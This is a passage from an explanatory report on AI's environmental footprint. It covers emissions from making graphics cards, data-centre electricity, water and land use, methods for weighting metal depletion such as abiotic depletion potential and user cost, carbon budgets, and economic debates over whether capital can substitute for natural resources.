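All these assessments depend on estimates of what it takes to make a graphics card, which combines a GPU with memory, a circuit board and a heat sink. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, compiled data on 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013. They estimate that carbon emissions from making one card have risen from around 50 to around 200 kilograms, as chips have become larger and the amount of memory has increased much more rapidly. Metal depletion per card has stayed roughly constant.

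The flat line for metals largely results from how the model is built. Morand and colleagues multiply each card's chip area and memory by fixed factors, then add a constant for everything else. They took that constant from a single card, Nvidia's A100, and it accounts for almost all of the estimated metal depletion, so the estimate for every card is about 0.006 kg Sb eq. When ADEME assessed six of the cards separately, its results ranged from about 0.0025 to 0.006 kg Sb eq.

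The rise in carbon is more believable because it follows from changes in the cards themselves, but its size is uncertain. The carbon factor for GPU chips comes from Intel processors made in 2016 and 2017, and newer chips with finer circuits take more energy and materials to make per square centimetre, so Morand and colleagues expect that they underestimated the newest cards. But they also assume that memory chips have never become denser, which raises the estimate for new cards. For an H100, they attribute 176 kilograms to memory, compared with 68 in Nvidia's own study, and 225 kilograms to the whole card. The Lucie assessment used Nvidia's total of 164, and the Moshi assessment used 270.

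Sales of AI cards have grown faster than the carbon emitted in making each one. Nvidia sold around 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. Total metal depletion has therefore risen steeply, even if the amount per card hasn't changed. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the cards sold in the year to September 2024 released 698 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (range 430 to 1,074).

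### One system beside the whole sector

Data centres also run video streaming, online games and online shops, so a total for all of them overstates what AI uses. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, June 2026), a United Nations University report, gives separate figures for AI, but the totals it presents first cover all data centres.

| | Electricity (TWh) | Carbon (million tonnes) | Water (trillion litres) | Land (square kilometres) |
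| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All data centres, 2025 | 448 | 189 | 4.5 | 6,900 |
| AI alone, 2025 | 93 | 40 | 0.9 | 1,400 |
| All data centres, 2030 | 945 | 399 | 9.3 | 14,500 |
| AI alone, 2030, if its share reaches 40% | 378 | 158 | 3.7 | 5,700 |

The carbon, water and land figures in this table cover only electricity generation. Making the hardware and cooling the data centres on site would add to them. The 2030 figures also use almost the same burden per kilowatt-hour as in 2025, as if the world's mix of power stations would stay the same. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, less than Aczel and colleagues give for 2030.

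The water column is the least certain. It is based on a world average of about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, while López-Rauhut and colleagues used between 1.1 and 4.9 litres for the six countries they compared. To compare a model's water use with the sector's, an analyst needs to use the same factor for both.

The IEA's electricity estimates are close to those of Aczel and colleagues. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. It also reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and expects it to triple by 2030. The figures for AI-focused data centres don't cover all AI use, because ordinary data centres can run AI models too.

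Single models look small next to these totals. Mistral Large 2's 20.4 kilotonnes are about one two-thousandth of the carbon from AI's electricity in 2025, and Lucie's 21 tonnes are about one two-millionth. These comparisons are rough because both models' figures include manufacturing and Mistral AI's total may cover more than a year.

Resource use that is a small share of the world total can be a large share of a local supply. Aczel and colleagues report that data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than the country's urban households combined. The grid operator has paused approvals of new data centre connections around Dublin until 2028.

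### Less carbon can mean more water and land

Developers often choose low-carbon electricity to try to reduce their footprint, but this can increase the use of other resources. Aczel and colleagues estimate that switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon by 72% on average, but multiplies water use by more than 30 and land use by 100. In Brazil, where hydropower dominates, carbon per kilowatt-hour is 77% below the world average, but water and land use are nearly three times the average.

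López-Rauhut and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they calculated the carbon emissions and water use that Moshi's electricity and cooling would have caused in other countries. In Poland, which relies on coal and gas, the project would have emitted 3,200 tonnes and consumed 6.9 million litres of water. In Sweden, which has hydropower and nuclear plants, it would have emitted 183 tonnes and consumed 26.9 million litres. Moving the work from Poland to Sweden would cut carbon emissions by 94% but almost quadruple water use.

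Low-carbon power does not always need more water. The Moshi figures are based on factors that set water use for wind and solar power at zero, although López-Rauhut and colleagues note that other sources give different values. Wind farms cover a lot of land, but farmers can usually still graze sheep between the turbines, while a reservoir floods the whole valley. The entry for land should therefore record both the area and what people can still do there.

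## Converting amounts used into depletion

An inventory gives the analyst a list of weights that are not comparable. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, describes a standard 15.8-kilogram server with about a kilogram of copper and 1.2 grams of gold. That is over 800 times as much copper as gold, but gold is much rarer in the earth's crust, so a gram of it is a far larger part of what later users could draw on. The analyst therefore multiplies each amount by a characterisation factor, which converts it into a common unit, and adds up the results.

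The right factor depends on what the analyst means by depletion. *Mineral resources in life cycle impact assessment—part I* (Sonderegger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) reviews the existing methods for the mineral task force. Some measure how much of a stock people have taken, some how much harder the next tonne will be to extract, and others the useful work that a material could do. A further group measures the developer's own supply risks, which don't belong in this account. Economists can also measure depletion in money.

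### Abiotic depletion potential

The usual factor for metals is the abiotic depletion potential (ADP), where "abiotic" means non-living. Mistral AI used it for Mistral Large 2, and so did Léobet and colleagues for Lucie, following a French reference document for AI assessments. The formula compares each metal with antimony, a scarce metal that serves only as a yardstick:

ADP of a metal = (E ÷ R²) for that metal ÷ (E ÷ R²) for antimony

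E is the amount of the metal that the world extracts in a year, and R is the size of the stock. E ÷ R is the fraction of the stock that miners remove each year, so it shows how fast the world is using the metal up. Dividing by R again accounts for one kilogram being a larger part of a small stock than of a large one. Antimony is the reference metal, with a factor of 1, so the results are in kilograms of antimony equivalent (kg Sb eq).

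Because the formula squares the stock estimate R, copper's factor falls to a quarter of its value if geologists double their estimate for copper and leave antimony's alone. If they double every estimate, including antimony's, no factor changes. The factors therefore show only how metals compare with one another, and a total in kg Sb eq doesn't measure how close the world is to running out of them.

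Analysts disagree about which stock to use. The main version of the method in *Abiotic resource depletion potentials (ADPs) for elements revisited* (van Oers, Guinée and Heijungs, 2019) counts all of a metal in the top 12 kilometres of the continental crust, although the deepest mines reach only about four. The amount that people will ever be able to extract would be a better measure, but nobody can know it because it depends on future technology. Crustal content is a stable substitute, but it ranks metals correctly only if people can eventually extract the same fraction of each one, and van Oers and colleagues acknowledge that they can't.

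The main alternative is economic reserves, the ore that companies could mine at a profit today. These figures are more realistic for the next few decades, but they change whenever prices or mining methods do. A 2002 report, *Abiotic resource depletion in LCA*, gives three sets of factors, based on crustal content, economic reserves and an estimate in between. Fossil fuels have had their own set of factors since then, so gas that a power station burns for a data centre belongs in a separate total.

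Some researchers prefer to leave out the extraction rate, because including it gives a low factor to metals that people hardly use yet, even if demand is about to grow. Sandén, Nordelöf and colleagues (2020) propose a crustal scarcity indicator that depends only on how concentrated an element is in the crust. They express it in kilograms of silicon equivalent, so its results cannot be added to a total in antimony equivalent.

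Gold dominates the ADP. Van Oers and colleagues calculate that it accounted for 72% of the world's total metal depletion in 2015, followed by copper with 8%. They don't regard this as a fault, since carbon dioxide similarly accounts for 65% of the total for global warming. But an AI system's score may therefore depend mostly on the thin layers of gold on its connectors and circuit boards.

### What 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent means

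Mistral AI reported 660 kg Sb eq for Mistral Large 2 and stated two of its factors, 2.35 for a kilogram of gold and 0.000000161 for a kilogram of copper. Dividing 660 by 2.35 gives about 281, so the whole mixture of metals and minerals scores as highly as extracting 281 kilograms of gold would. The amount of gold actually mined for the model may have been smaller.

Mistral AI didn't say which table its factors come from, and the factors differ widely from those that van Oers and colleagues list. The last two columns below show how much gold or copper would score 660 kg Sb eq under each set of factors.

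| Factors | Gold | Copper | 660 kg Sb eq in gold | 660 kg Sb eq in copper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral AI | 2.35 | 0.000000161 | 281 kg | 4.1 million tonnes |
| Older table, with 1999 production | 52 | 0.0014 | 12.7 kg | 470 tonnes |
| Updated table, with production from 1970 to 2015 | 1,400 | 0.021 | 0.47 kg | 31 tonnes |

The 660 kg Sb eq would change if Mistral AI recalculated it with another table of factors, so the rows are not three estimates of what Mistral Large 2 depleted. For example, if the whole total came from gold, the same 281 kilograms would come to about 393,000 kg Sb eq under the updated factor.

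Mistral AI's copper factor is particularly hard to explain. It makes a kilogram of gold count as much as 14.6 million kilograms of copper, compared with 37,000 in the older table and 67,000 in the updated one. The 4.1 million tonnes in the first row are nearly a fifth of the copper mined worldwide each year. The factor may be a misprint or come from a different version of the method.

Gold's factor rose from 52 to 1,400 because the update uses better data. The older table relied partly on estimates of the crust's composition from 1924, while the update uses a compilation from 2014. With the new estimates, gold's factor stays between 1,200 and 1,500 whichever production period is chosen, so nearly all of the rise must come from the revised stocks. A fivefold change in gold's stock relative to antimony's is enough to produce it, because the formula squares that ratio. Copper's factor rose 15-fold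 and iron's 13-fold in the same update, which suggests that a new figure for antimony caused part of the change.

An analyst can avoid depending on antimony by dividing a product's score by the world's total for one year, calculated with the same factors. The result is a fraction of a year's global depletion. Van Oers and colleagues give the formula. Publishing that fraction along with the factor table would make a developer's figure much easier to compare with others.

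Converting old assessments to a new table is difficult because many analysts start from components rather than metals. Morand and colleagues, for instance, use 0.58 milligrams of antimony equivalent for each square centimetre of GPU chip and about a sixth of that for memory chips. To apply the updated gold factor, an analyst would first have to find out how much gold those figures are based on.

### Extra ore and exergy

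Miners often start with the richest ore they can find. When it runs out, they have to dig up and crush more rock for each kilogram of metal. The surplus ore potential estimates this extra rock. Suppose miners will extract the world's remaining copper in three equal portions, from ore that contains 1%, then 0.5% and finally 0.25% copper. If they recover all the metal, they need 100, 200 and 400 kilograms of ore for each kilogram of copper. Compared with today's 100 kilograms, the surplus is 0, 100 and 300 kilograms, or 133 on average. Each kilogram of copper in a new server would then count as 133 kilograms of surplus ore.

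The actual method replaces the three steps with a smooth curve fitted to the grades and sizes of known deposits. It also needs an end point, which the mineral task force's preferred version sets at 0.01% of the metal in the top three kilometres of crust. The method's developers had enough data to calculate factors for only 18 resources, so they estimated factors for the other 57 from their market prices.

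Surplus ore comes closer than a total in antimony to measuring something later people would notice, because they would have to burn more fuel, leave more waste rock and pay more for the metal. But it is not certain that mining causes ore grades to fall. One task force member, from the exploration and mining industry, refused to support the method, and Berger and colleagues agree that nobody has measured how much of the decline comes from extraction and how much from prices and technology. Menezes Cunha, Pirard and Drnek (2026), in *Resource accessibility and depletion assessments*, report that many copper mines have lowered the poorest grade they will process from around 1.5% to around 0.5%. They attribute this to rising demand and better technology, which have made poor ore worth mining. Still, even with the best machines, rich ore costs less to mine than poor ore, so using it up can leave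 later users paying more than they otherwise would, even while mining gets cheaper.

Exergy methods instead measure a resource by its exergy, the maximum useful work that someone could obtain by bringing it into balance with its surroundings. Copper in a deposit has exergy because it is far more concentrated than copper dissolved in seawater. Exergy gives fuels, metals, water, land and wind a common unit, but hardly anyone buys copper for the work it could do in this sense, so its exergy is a poor measure of what people would lose without it.

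### Scarcity rent and user cost

Suppose a mine owner can sell some copper today for 100 euros more than it costs to extract. Investing that 100 euros at 5% would give the owner 105 euros next year, so waiting makes sense only if the copper will bring a profit of at least 105 euros next year. The economist Harold Hotelling argued in 1931 that a competitive market settles where owners gain equally from selling and from waiting. The price minus the cost of extraction must therefore rise each year at the rate of interest.

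This gap between price and extraction cost is the scarcity rent. *The taxation of nonrenewable natural resources* (Gaudet and Lasserre, 2015) attributes it entirely to the resource being nonrenewable.

An owner who spends the whole rent is living partly off capital, because one day the mine will be empty. In 1989 the economist Salah El Serafy proposed a way to separate the part that is true income from the part that the owner would have to reinvest, which is the user cost. Let A be the yearly receipts after extraction costs, r the interest rate and n the number of years that the resource will last after this one. To shorten the formulas, let v stand for 1 ÷ (1 + r), which is what one euro next year is worth today. The receipts from the mine are then worth

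A × (1 + v + v² + … + vⁿ) = A × (1 − vⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − v)

A permanent income of X a year is worth

X × (1 + v + v² + …) = X ÷ (1 − v)

The owner can afford the permanent income that has the same value as the mine. Setting the two expressions equal gives X = A × (1 − vⁿ⁺¹). What remains of the receipts is the user cost:

user cost = A − X = A × vⁿ⁺¹ = A ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ⁺¹

With 40 years of reserves and a rate of 3%, the user cost is about 30% of net receipts. An owner who receives 100 million euros a year can spend 70 million and has to invest 30 million. By the time the mine is empty, the investments will pay 70 million a year permanently. At 7%, the investments grow faster, so the owner needs to set aside only 6 million a year, about a fifth as much.

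At a discount rate of zero, all net receipts would be user cost. The World Bank deducts the whole rent on each unit extracted when it adjusts national accounts. Diewert and Fox (2016) find that this agrees with the traditional way of costing the use of an asset if expectations at the start of the year come true, but they recommend the traditional method as more practical. Cairns (2019), in *El Serafy’s Template for Nonrenewable-Resource Accounting*, extends El Serafy's approach so that accountants can build national figures from those for single mines.

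LIME2, a life cycle assessment method, already turns the user cost into characterisation factors. It divides the yearly user cost of a mineral by the amount miners produce to give a sum of money per kilogram. The task force recommends it only provisionally, partly because it covers just 19 minerals and partly because of doubts about the interest rate. Some members also questioned whether a formula meant for a whole society's income applies to a single mineral.

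The server from *Expert Assessment* shows how much the choice of measure matters. The user costs below are based on prices and extraction costs from *The Social Cost of Sub-Soil Resource Use* (Huppertz, Weidema and colleagues, 2019), which estimates that known copper reserves will last 39 years and known gold reserves 19.

| Measure | 1 kg of copper | 1.2 g of gold | Which counts for more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
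| Weight | 1,000 g | 1.2 g | Copper, over 800 times |
| ADP, older table | 0.0014 kg Sb eq | 0.062 kg Sb eq | Gold, 45 times |
| ADP, updated table | 0.021 kg Sb eq | 1.7 kg Sb eq | Gold, 80 times |
| User cost at 3% | €0.55 | €5.0 | Gold, 9 times |
| User cost at 7% | €0.12 | €2.3 | Gold, 19 times |

The gold figures in euros are rough, because Huppertz and colleagues had no data on the cost of extracting gold and assumed it was 75% of the price. Even so, the user cost of the two metals together is only a few euros for a machine that may sell for thousands. By this measure, the loss of metal is a small part of what an AI system takes from later generations.

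### Whether the buyer has already paid

An AI developer who buys a server pays for its copper, and the price of copper includes the scarcity rent, so charging the developer again for depletion could seem wrong. Huppertz and colleagues point to a handbook by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft that assigns no extra cost to mineral depletion, on the assumption that market prices already cover it.

This works only if mine owners value the future as much as society should. Huppertz and colleagues give two reasons, both from Solow, to think they don't. A private investor demands a higher return because a single project may fail, while a society spreads that risk over many projects and people. Taxes on investment income also raise the return investors demand. Owners who discount the future too heavily sell too early and too cheaply, so the price contains too little rent.

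To correct for this, Huppertz and colleagues compare a market rate of 5.5% with a social rate that starts at 3% and declines over time. They conclude that the rent should be up to 2.42 times as high. With other assumptions about the rates and the time until depletion, the factor falls as low as 1.36. It would also be lower if buyers used less when prices rose, a response their calculation ignores.

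They then multiply the existing rent by 2.42 and add the result to the market price, which adds 60% for gold. But the market price already includes the rent once. If the two rates were equal, the factor would be 1 and their formula would still add the whole rent, although by their own argument the buyer would owe nothing more. They should add only 1.42 times the rent, which for gold is a little over a third of the market price.

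Actual prices may not follow Hotelling's rule closely. Huppertz and colleagues cite a study which found that the market values of oil and gas properties were generally about half of what the rule predicts. Menezes Cunha and colleagues cite a study of metals in which crustal abundance explained 21% of the differences in price between metals and the energy needed for production explained 43%.

Even a price that included the right amount of rent would not by itself compensate later generations for the copper used. The developer pays the mine's owner, and someone who needs copper in 2090 gets nothing from that payment unless the owner or a government invests it. The payment is a good reason not to charge the developer the full user cost as well, but the account should still record the copper as depleted.

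### The same car under different methods

In the task force's electric car test, gold dominated the main version of the ADP, which estimates the stock R from crustal content. With the same formula but R estimated from economic reserves, tantalum dominated, because miners were extracting it quickly compared with the small amount of ore then worth mining. Every method used the same inventory for the car, which listed 34 elements, 37 other minerals and aggregates such as gravel, and 4 energy carriers.

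The same thing could happen with a server, because electronics makers use both gold and tantalum. An engineer who saved gold by using more tantalum would improve the server's score under one version and worsen it under the other. Berger and colleagues consider the data on tantalum uncertain and read the result as a sign of possible shortages in the next few decades. They recommend crustal content as the baseline for an account of what later generations lose, with other depletion methods as a check.

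Nickel and copper contributed heavily to the results for surplus ore and user cost. Under the exergy method, gravel made a relatively large contribution because the inventory included the roads the car drives on. Most other methods have no factor for gravel, and in the final chart a material with no factor looks the same as a harmless one. Data centres also contain a lot of gravel in their concrete, so an analyst assessing one should list the materials that have no factor.

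Part of the disagreement can arise before anyone applies a factor. Many ores contain several metals, such as copper and gold. Some databases assign each metal to the product that contains it, while others divide the whole ore according to what the metals sell for. Under the second approach, a plain copper cable can appear to have used gold. Gold's factors are thousands of times higher than copper's, so even a trace of gold in the records for copper can change the result. The task force could not agree on which approach is better.

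### Reserves that grow as people mine them

Menezes Cunha and colleagues show that reserves have mostly not shrunk as people mined them. Known copper reserves were enough for about 40 years of production throughout the period from 2010 to 2017, and recent figures of one billion tonnes of reserves and 22 million tonnes of yearly production give about 45 years. They also cite a comparison of 22 minerals between 1995 and 2015 that covered resources, which also include deposits that may become profitable later. The reported amount stayed the same for 11 minerals, rose for 10 (tripling for some, such as lithium and cobalt), and fell only for copper, by about 10%.

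Reserves behave this way because they are a sort of inventory. Exploration costs money, so companies have little reason to prove the existence of ore that they won't need for a century. This is a problem for the user cost formula. If a country's copper always has 40 years left, the owners would have to set aside 30% of their receipts every year under the formula to prepare for the copper running out, even though that date never gets any closer.

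Adelman, DeSilva and Koehn (2009), in *User cost in oil production*, accept the objection, call the assumption of a fixed stock "superfluous and wrong", and redefine user cost as the present value of expected increases in the cost of developing new supplies. On this view, a barrel of oil used today costs later users something only if it forces them to turn to more expensive oil sooner. This is similar to the idea behind surplus ore, but measured in money.

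Supporters of the ADP can reply that crustal content does not grow when a company finds a new deposit. But most of the metal counted in crustal content is in ordinary rock that nobody is ever likely to process. Menezes Cunha and colleagues also object to using the same depth for every metal. Aluminium ore forms near the surface, and mining it as deep as gold would not be profitable. Counting all the aluminium far below makes its stock look too large and its factor too small.

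They conclude from rough published estimates that the amount people could eventually extract is large enough for scarcity not to be the main concern. If they are right, an AI developer's copper use is unlikely to leave anyone in the future without copper. More plausibly, some later users will have to pay more, or accept a new mine near their homes, because other people have taken the easiest ore to reach.

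### Metal that people can still recover

Every method so far treats metal as used once it is mined. Menezes Cunha and colleagues reject this because later users lose the metal only through dissipation, for example when a recycler melts a circuit board into an alloy that nobody can separate. The task force expects future methods to count dissipation, but for now it recommends the ADP as the best available approximation. A minority wanted a lower level of recommendation because the method ignores metal already in use.

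Depletion can look much larger when it is measured by extraction rather than dissipation. Suppose a recycler recovers one gram of the 1.2 grams of gold in a server and sells it to another manufacturer. An account based on extraction would record 1.2 grams of depletion, while one based on dissipation would record 0.2 grams. Van Oers and Guinée have suggested adapting the ADP formula to measure dissipation. E would become the amount of metal lost from human use each year, and R would include the metal in products as well as in the ground.

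Nobody has yet put this into practice. Databases record what miners extract, but rarely what owners and recyclers lose. The line between recoverable and lost metal also moves with prices and technology, so metal that looks lost in a landfill today may be worth recovering in 2060. The ADP counts only the metal that a mine produces, although Berger and colleagues recommend also including the metal lost in the mine's waste.

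The argument that mined metal is not lost is also weaker for some metals than for others. Menezes Cunha and colleagues cite a forecast that half of all extracted metal will still be in use after a century, most of it iron, but that specialty metals will probably be lost completely. Some electronic products combine so many elements that no affordable process can separate them, which one study calls "lost by design". Metal still in use is also unavailable to other people. An account can therefore list the metal in working servers as occupied, and move to depletion whatever the recycler is not expected to recover.

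### Factors for water and carbon

Water use needs to be weighted by location, just as metal use needs to be weighted by rarity. A widely used method called AWARE, short for "available water remaining", takes the water in a river basin and subtracts what people and ecosystems there need. It then compares what is left per square metre with the world average. A basin with half the average gets a factor of 2, and one with ten times the average gets 0.1. The method caps factors at 100. A thousand cubic metres would therefore count as 100 in a very wet basin and as 100,000 in the driest ones.

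Weighting water use by scarcity can reverse a comparison between sites. Moshi's electricity and cooling would have consumed almost four times as much water in Sweden as in Poland. But if water were more than four times as scarce where the Polish power stations draw it, the scarcity-weighted total would be higher in Poland. Scarcity factors also differ between months, so an annual average can understate scarcity in a dry August.

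Water scores also depend much more than metal scores on how operators run a data centre. When López-Rauhut and colleagues varied the overhead for cooling and other equipment, and how hard the GPUs worked, Moshi's water consumption ranged from 11.9 to 21.2 million litres, but its depletion score ranged only from 8.12 to 8.25 kg Sb eq. An operator can therefore still reduce the water total after buying the hardware, but can do little about the metal except keep the servers in use for longer.

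AWARE measures competition for water that rain renews. For an aquifer that refills slowly, the analyst should instead compare the amount pumped with the amount left in the ground, as they would for an ore.

For carbon dioxide, the matching stock is the remaining carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that people could emit 1,150 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. At around 40 billion tonnes a year, the world has since used about a quarter of that. Dividing the rest equally among everyone alive gives each person a little over 100 tonnes for the whole of the future.

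On that basis, the 20.4 kilotonnes that Mistral AI reported for Mistral Large 2 equal the entire remaining shares of about 190 people, and Lucie's 21 tonnes equal a fifth of one person's. The comparison is approximate because both totals include other greenhouse gases, while the budget covers only carbon dioxide. A budget for 1.5°C is far smaller, so under that limit the same emissions would equal many more people's shares.

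Exploration can enlarge copper reserves, but people can extend the carbon budget only by removing carbon dioxide from the air. If governments let emissions exceed the budget, the entry should instead record the harm from a warmer climate, such as failed harvests and flooded homes.

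## Allowing for substitutes

The usual depletion factors rank the gold in a server far above its copper, but they don't account for whether later users could use something else. If silver could replace gold in most circuits but nothing could match copper in motors, people might miss the copper more. To work out which options depletion forecloses, an analyst has to estimate how well substitutes could replace what the AI system used.

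### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If gas becomes 1% more expensive relative to machinery, and factories respond by using 2% more machinery per unit of gas to make the same quantity of goods, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more machinery per unit of gas, it is 0.5.

Economists often assume that this number stays the same however scarce an input becomes. With produced capital K and a natural input R, that assumption gives the constant-elasticity production function:

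Q = (a × Kᵖ + (1 − a) × Rᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Q is output, a is the weight on capital and σ is the elasticity. The exponent 1 ÷ p is undefined when σ is exactly 1, but as σ approaches 1, the function approaches the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, Q = Kᵃ × R¹⁻ᵃ.

Take equal weights and set both inputs to 1, so that output is also 1. Then halve the natural input and ask how much capital would keep output at 1. At an elasticity of 2, p is ½:

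½ × √K + ½ × √0.5 = 1, so √K = 1.293 and K = 1.67

At an elasticity of 1, K × 0.5 has to equal 1, so K = 2. At 0.5, p is −1:

½ ÷ K + ½ ÷ 0.5 = 1, so ½ ÷ K = 0

No finite amount of capital satisfies the last equation. Adding machines brings output closer and closer to 1, but never all the way.

| Natural input left | Capital needed at elasticity 2 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
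| 0.9 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 4 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 4 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The first row shows why the elasticity is hard to estimate from experience. After a 10% cut, all three economies need almost the same extra capital, although one could do without the resource entirely and another will reach a point where more capital can't make up for further cuts.

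### When consumption can last on a shrinking resource

In 1974 Robert Solow asked whether people could consume the same amount forever while drawing on a finite stock. Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, reconstructs the model and the long argument that followed. Solow assumed a constant population and no technical progress. At elasticities above 1 the question is trivial, because production can continue without the resource. Below 1, each unit of the resource can yield only a limited amount of output. In the example above, output at an elasticity of 0.5 can never exceed twice the natural input, so a stock of 100 units yields at most 200 units of output in total. Hamilton, in *Sustainable Development, the Hartwick Rule and Optimal Growth*, finds that consumption has to decline when the elasticity is below 1.

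That leaves an elasticity of exactly 1, which Solow studied with labour as a third input. He showed that consumption can stay constant forever only if output responds more strongly to capital than to the resource. Suppose 10% more capital raises output by about 3%, and 10% more of the resource raises it by about 0.5%. Each time the resource flow halves, capital has to grow by only 12% to compensate. If the two figures were swapped, capital would have to grow 64-fold. The table gives capital and the resource equal weights, which doesn't meet Solow's condition, so even the economy with an elasticity of 1 could not keep its consumption constant forever.

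Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published a related model in the same journal issue. In it, people maximise the total well-being of all generations, but discount later well-being. At an elasticity of 1 and without technical progress, consumption eventually falls towards zero, even where Solow's condition holds. People could build enough capital to replace the resource, but they don't because of the discounting.

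### Whether capital can replace materials at all

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who wanted production theory to be consistent with thermodynamics, thought these models described something impossible. He argued in 1979 that machines and workers turn materials into products, so adding machines can reduce waste but cannot replace the materials. He also objected that building machines uses up resources. Couix finds this objection insufficient, because in the models new capital already comes out of output that took resources to produce. The main disagreement is over whether there is a limit to what people can get from one unit of a resource.

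His former student Herman Daly revived the criticism in 1997 in the journal *Ecological Economics*. Costanza (1997) explains in the issue's editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, that the journal gave Solow and Joseph Stiglitz the chance to reply because Daly's article was almost a direct challenge to them. Daly compared their production function to a recipe for making a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. In *Sustainable Development*, Daly (2006) accepts that one material can replace another, such as aluminium for copper, but describes the scope for replacing materials with labour or capital as "a small margin soon exhausted".

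Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered that economists measure output by the value of its services, and that this value can rise while the weight of material falls. A drinks can contained far less aluminium than one made a few years earlier, and a calculator weighing a few ounces could do statistical work that had once required pounds of machinery. He added that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, although their equations run to infinity. Solow, in his reply, called substitution between renewable and nonrenewable resources "the essence of the matter".

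Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. The original models contain no renewable resource, so they can't represent the kind of substitution Solow considered essential. Daly argued from the conservation of matter, which limits the weight of a cake but is harder to apply to the value of a service. Robert Ayres, an ecological economist who took part in the debate, also doubted that the services people can get from a given material have a finite limit. By 2009 Solow himself thought it more realistic to study the switch to renewable energy than to ask how long a finite resource could support constant consumption, which Couix reads as something of a concession.

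If the models hold for only 50 to 60 years, as Stiglitz says, an analyst accounting for an AI system's resource use can't rely on them for people who will want copper in 2150. Still, both sides agree that one material can often replace another, so the analyst can start with those replacements, as long as they also record the extra demand for the substitute.

### Critical natural capital and thresholds

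Some parts of nature do things that people or ecosystems need and that nothing else can do. Economists call these critical natural capital. A stable climate is the obvious example for AI, since carbon dioxide from a gas-fired power station affects it wherever the station is.

Many natural systems also have thresholds beyond which they change abruptly. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, mention that small increases in the use of clean water have led to drastic falls in fish stocks. They point out that once a fish species is extinct, nobody can choose how much of it to replace with breadcrumbs in a fishcake. Firms that don't know where a threshold lies may behave as if the resource were easy to replace, so records from before a collapse can make substitution look easier than it is.

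A constant elasticity leaves out thresholds. Suppose an aquifer starts at 1 and only the water above 0.4 is usable, because the wells run dry below that level. Halving the aquifer cuts the usable water from 0.6 to 0.1. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, keeping output constant then takes six times the capital, compared with twice if there were no threshold. If the aquifer falls to 0.4, no amount of capital can keep output constant.

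An analyst should therefore find out how close a resource is to any threshold before applying an elasticity. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the analyst should report the resource's current level and rate of decline, and not assume that a substitute will become available.

### How well other materials can replace 62 metals

The most systematic evidence on metals comes from Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *On the materials basis of modern society*. For each of 62 metals and metalloids, they identified the uses, typically three to five, that made up at least 80% of its consumption by weight in 2008. They searched the literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best substitute for each use, then rated the substitute's performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

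None of the 62 had exemplary substitutes for all its main uses. For a dozen, the substitutes for the main uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. Aluminium and zinc did fairly well, but copper, lead, chromium and manganese had no good substitutes for their main uses. Their ratings for tungsten show how much the answer can vary within one metal:

| Use of tungsten | Share of use | Best substitute | Performance |
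| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard carbides for cutting and mining tools | 50% | Boron nitride | Adequate |
| Filaments, electrodes and welding | 15% | Molybdenum | Good |
| Tool steels | 8.5% | Molybdenum | Good |
| Turbine alloys | 8.5% | Nickel and molybdenum alloys | Good |
| Other | 18% | Varies | Not rated |

Molybdenum appears in three of the rows. If tungsten ran short, all three groups of users would want molybdenum at once, and rating each use separately doesn't account for that. Graedel and colleagues note a similar problem with the rare earths and the platinum group, where the best substitute for one metal is generally another from the same group, with the same supply risk.

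They conclude that higher prices often won't produce a suitable substitute. Their survey only partly supports this, because it rated materials people already knew about and did not measure how buyers respond to prices. They themselves describe how General Motors and other laboratories developed magnets without cobalt after a civil war in Zaire cut the supply in the 1970s. General Electric later developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium. In both cases engineers had to create a new material, which takes years, so the survey's ratings are a better guide to the next decade than to the next century.

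### Estimates for energy and land

Economists usually estimate the elasticity for energy and land from what firms bought at different prices. Cohen and colleagues collected such estimates and found that the result can depend on how elasticity is defined. For American manufacturing between 1947 and 1971, one definition gives about −3 for capital and energy, making them complements, while another gives about +0.3 from the same data, making them substitutes.

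When energy becomes more expensive, the Allen elasticity tracks how much machinery firms use, while the Morishima elasticity tracks the ratio of machinery to energy. If firms cut machinery by 1% and energy by 3%, the ratio rises, so the Morishima measure counts the two as substitutes even though firms are using less of both. An earlier survey found capital and energy to be substitutes by this measure in 144 of 148 cases. This count could overstate how often capital replaced energy, because extra labour may have made up for the energy in some of those cases.

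| Inputs | Data | Morishima elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital and energy | Canadian metal industry, 1961–2003 | 0.13 to 0.69 |
| Capital and energy | Canadian cement industry, 1961–2003 | 0.16 to 0.53 |
| Capital and materials | Canadian metal industry, 1961–2003 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Physical and human capital together, and energy | 67 countries | 0.48 |
| Physical and human capital together, and land resources | 67 countries | 1.14 |

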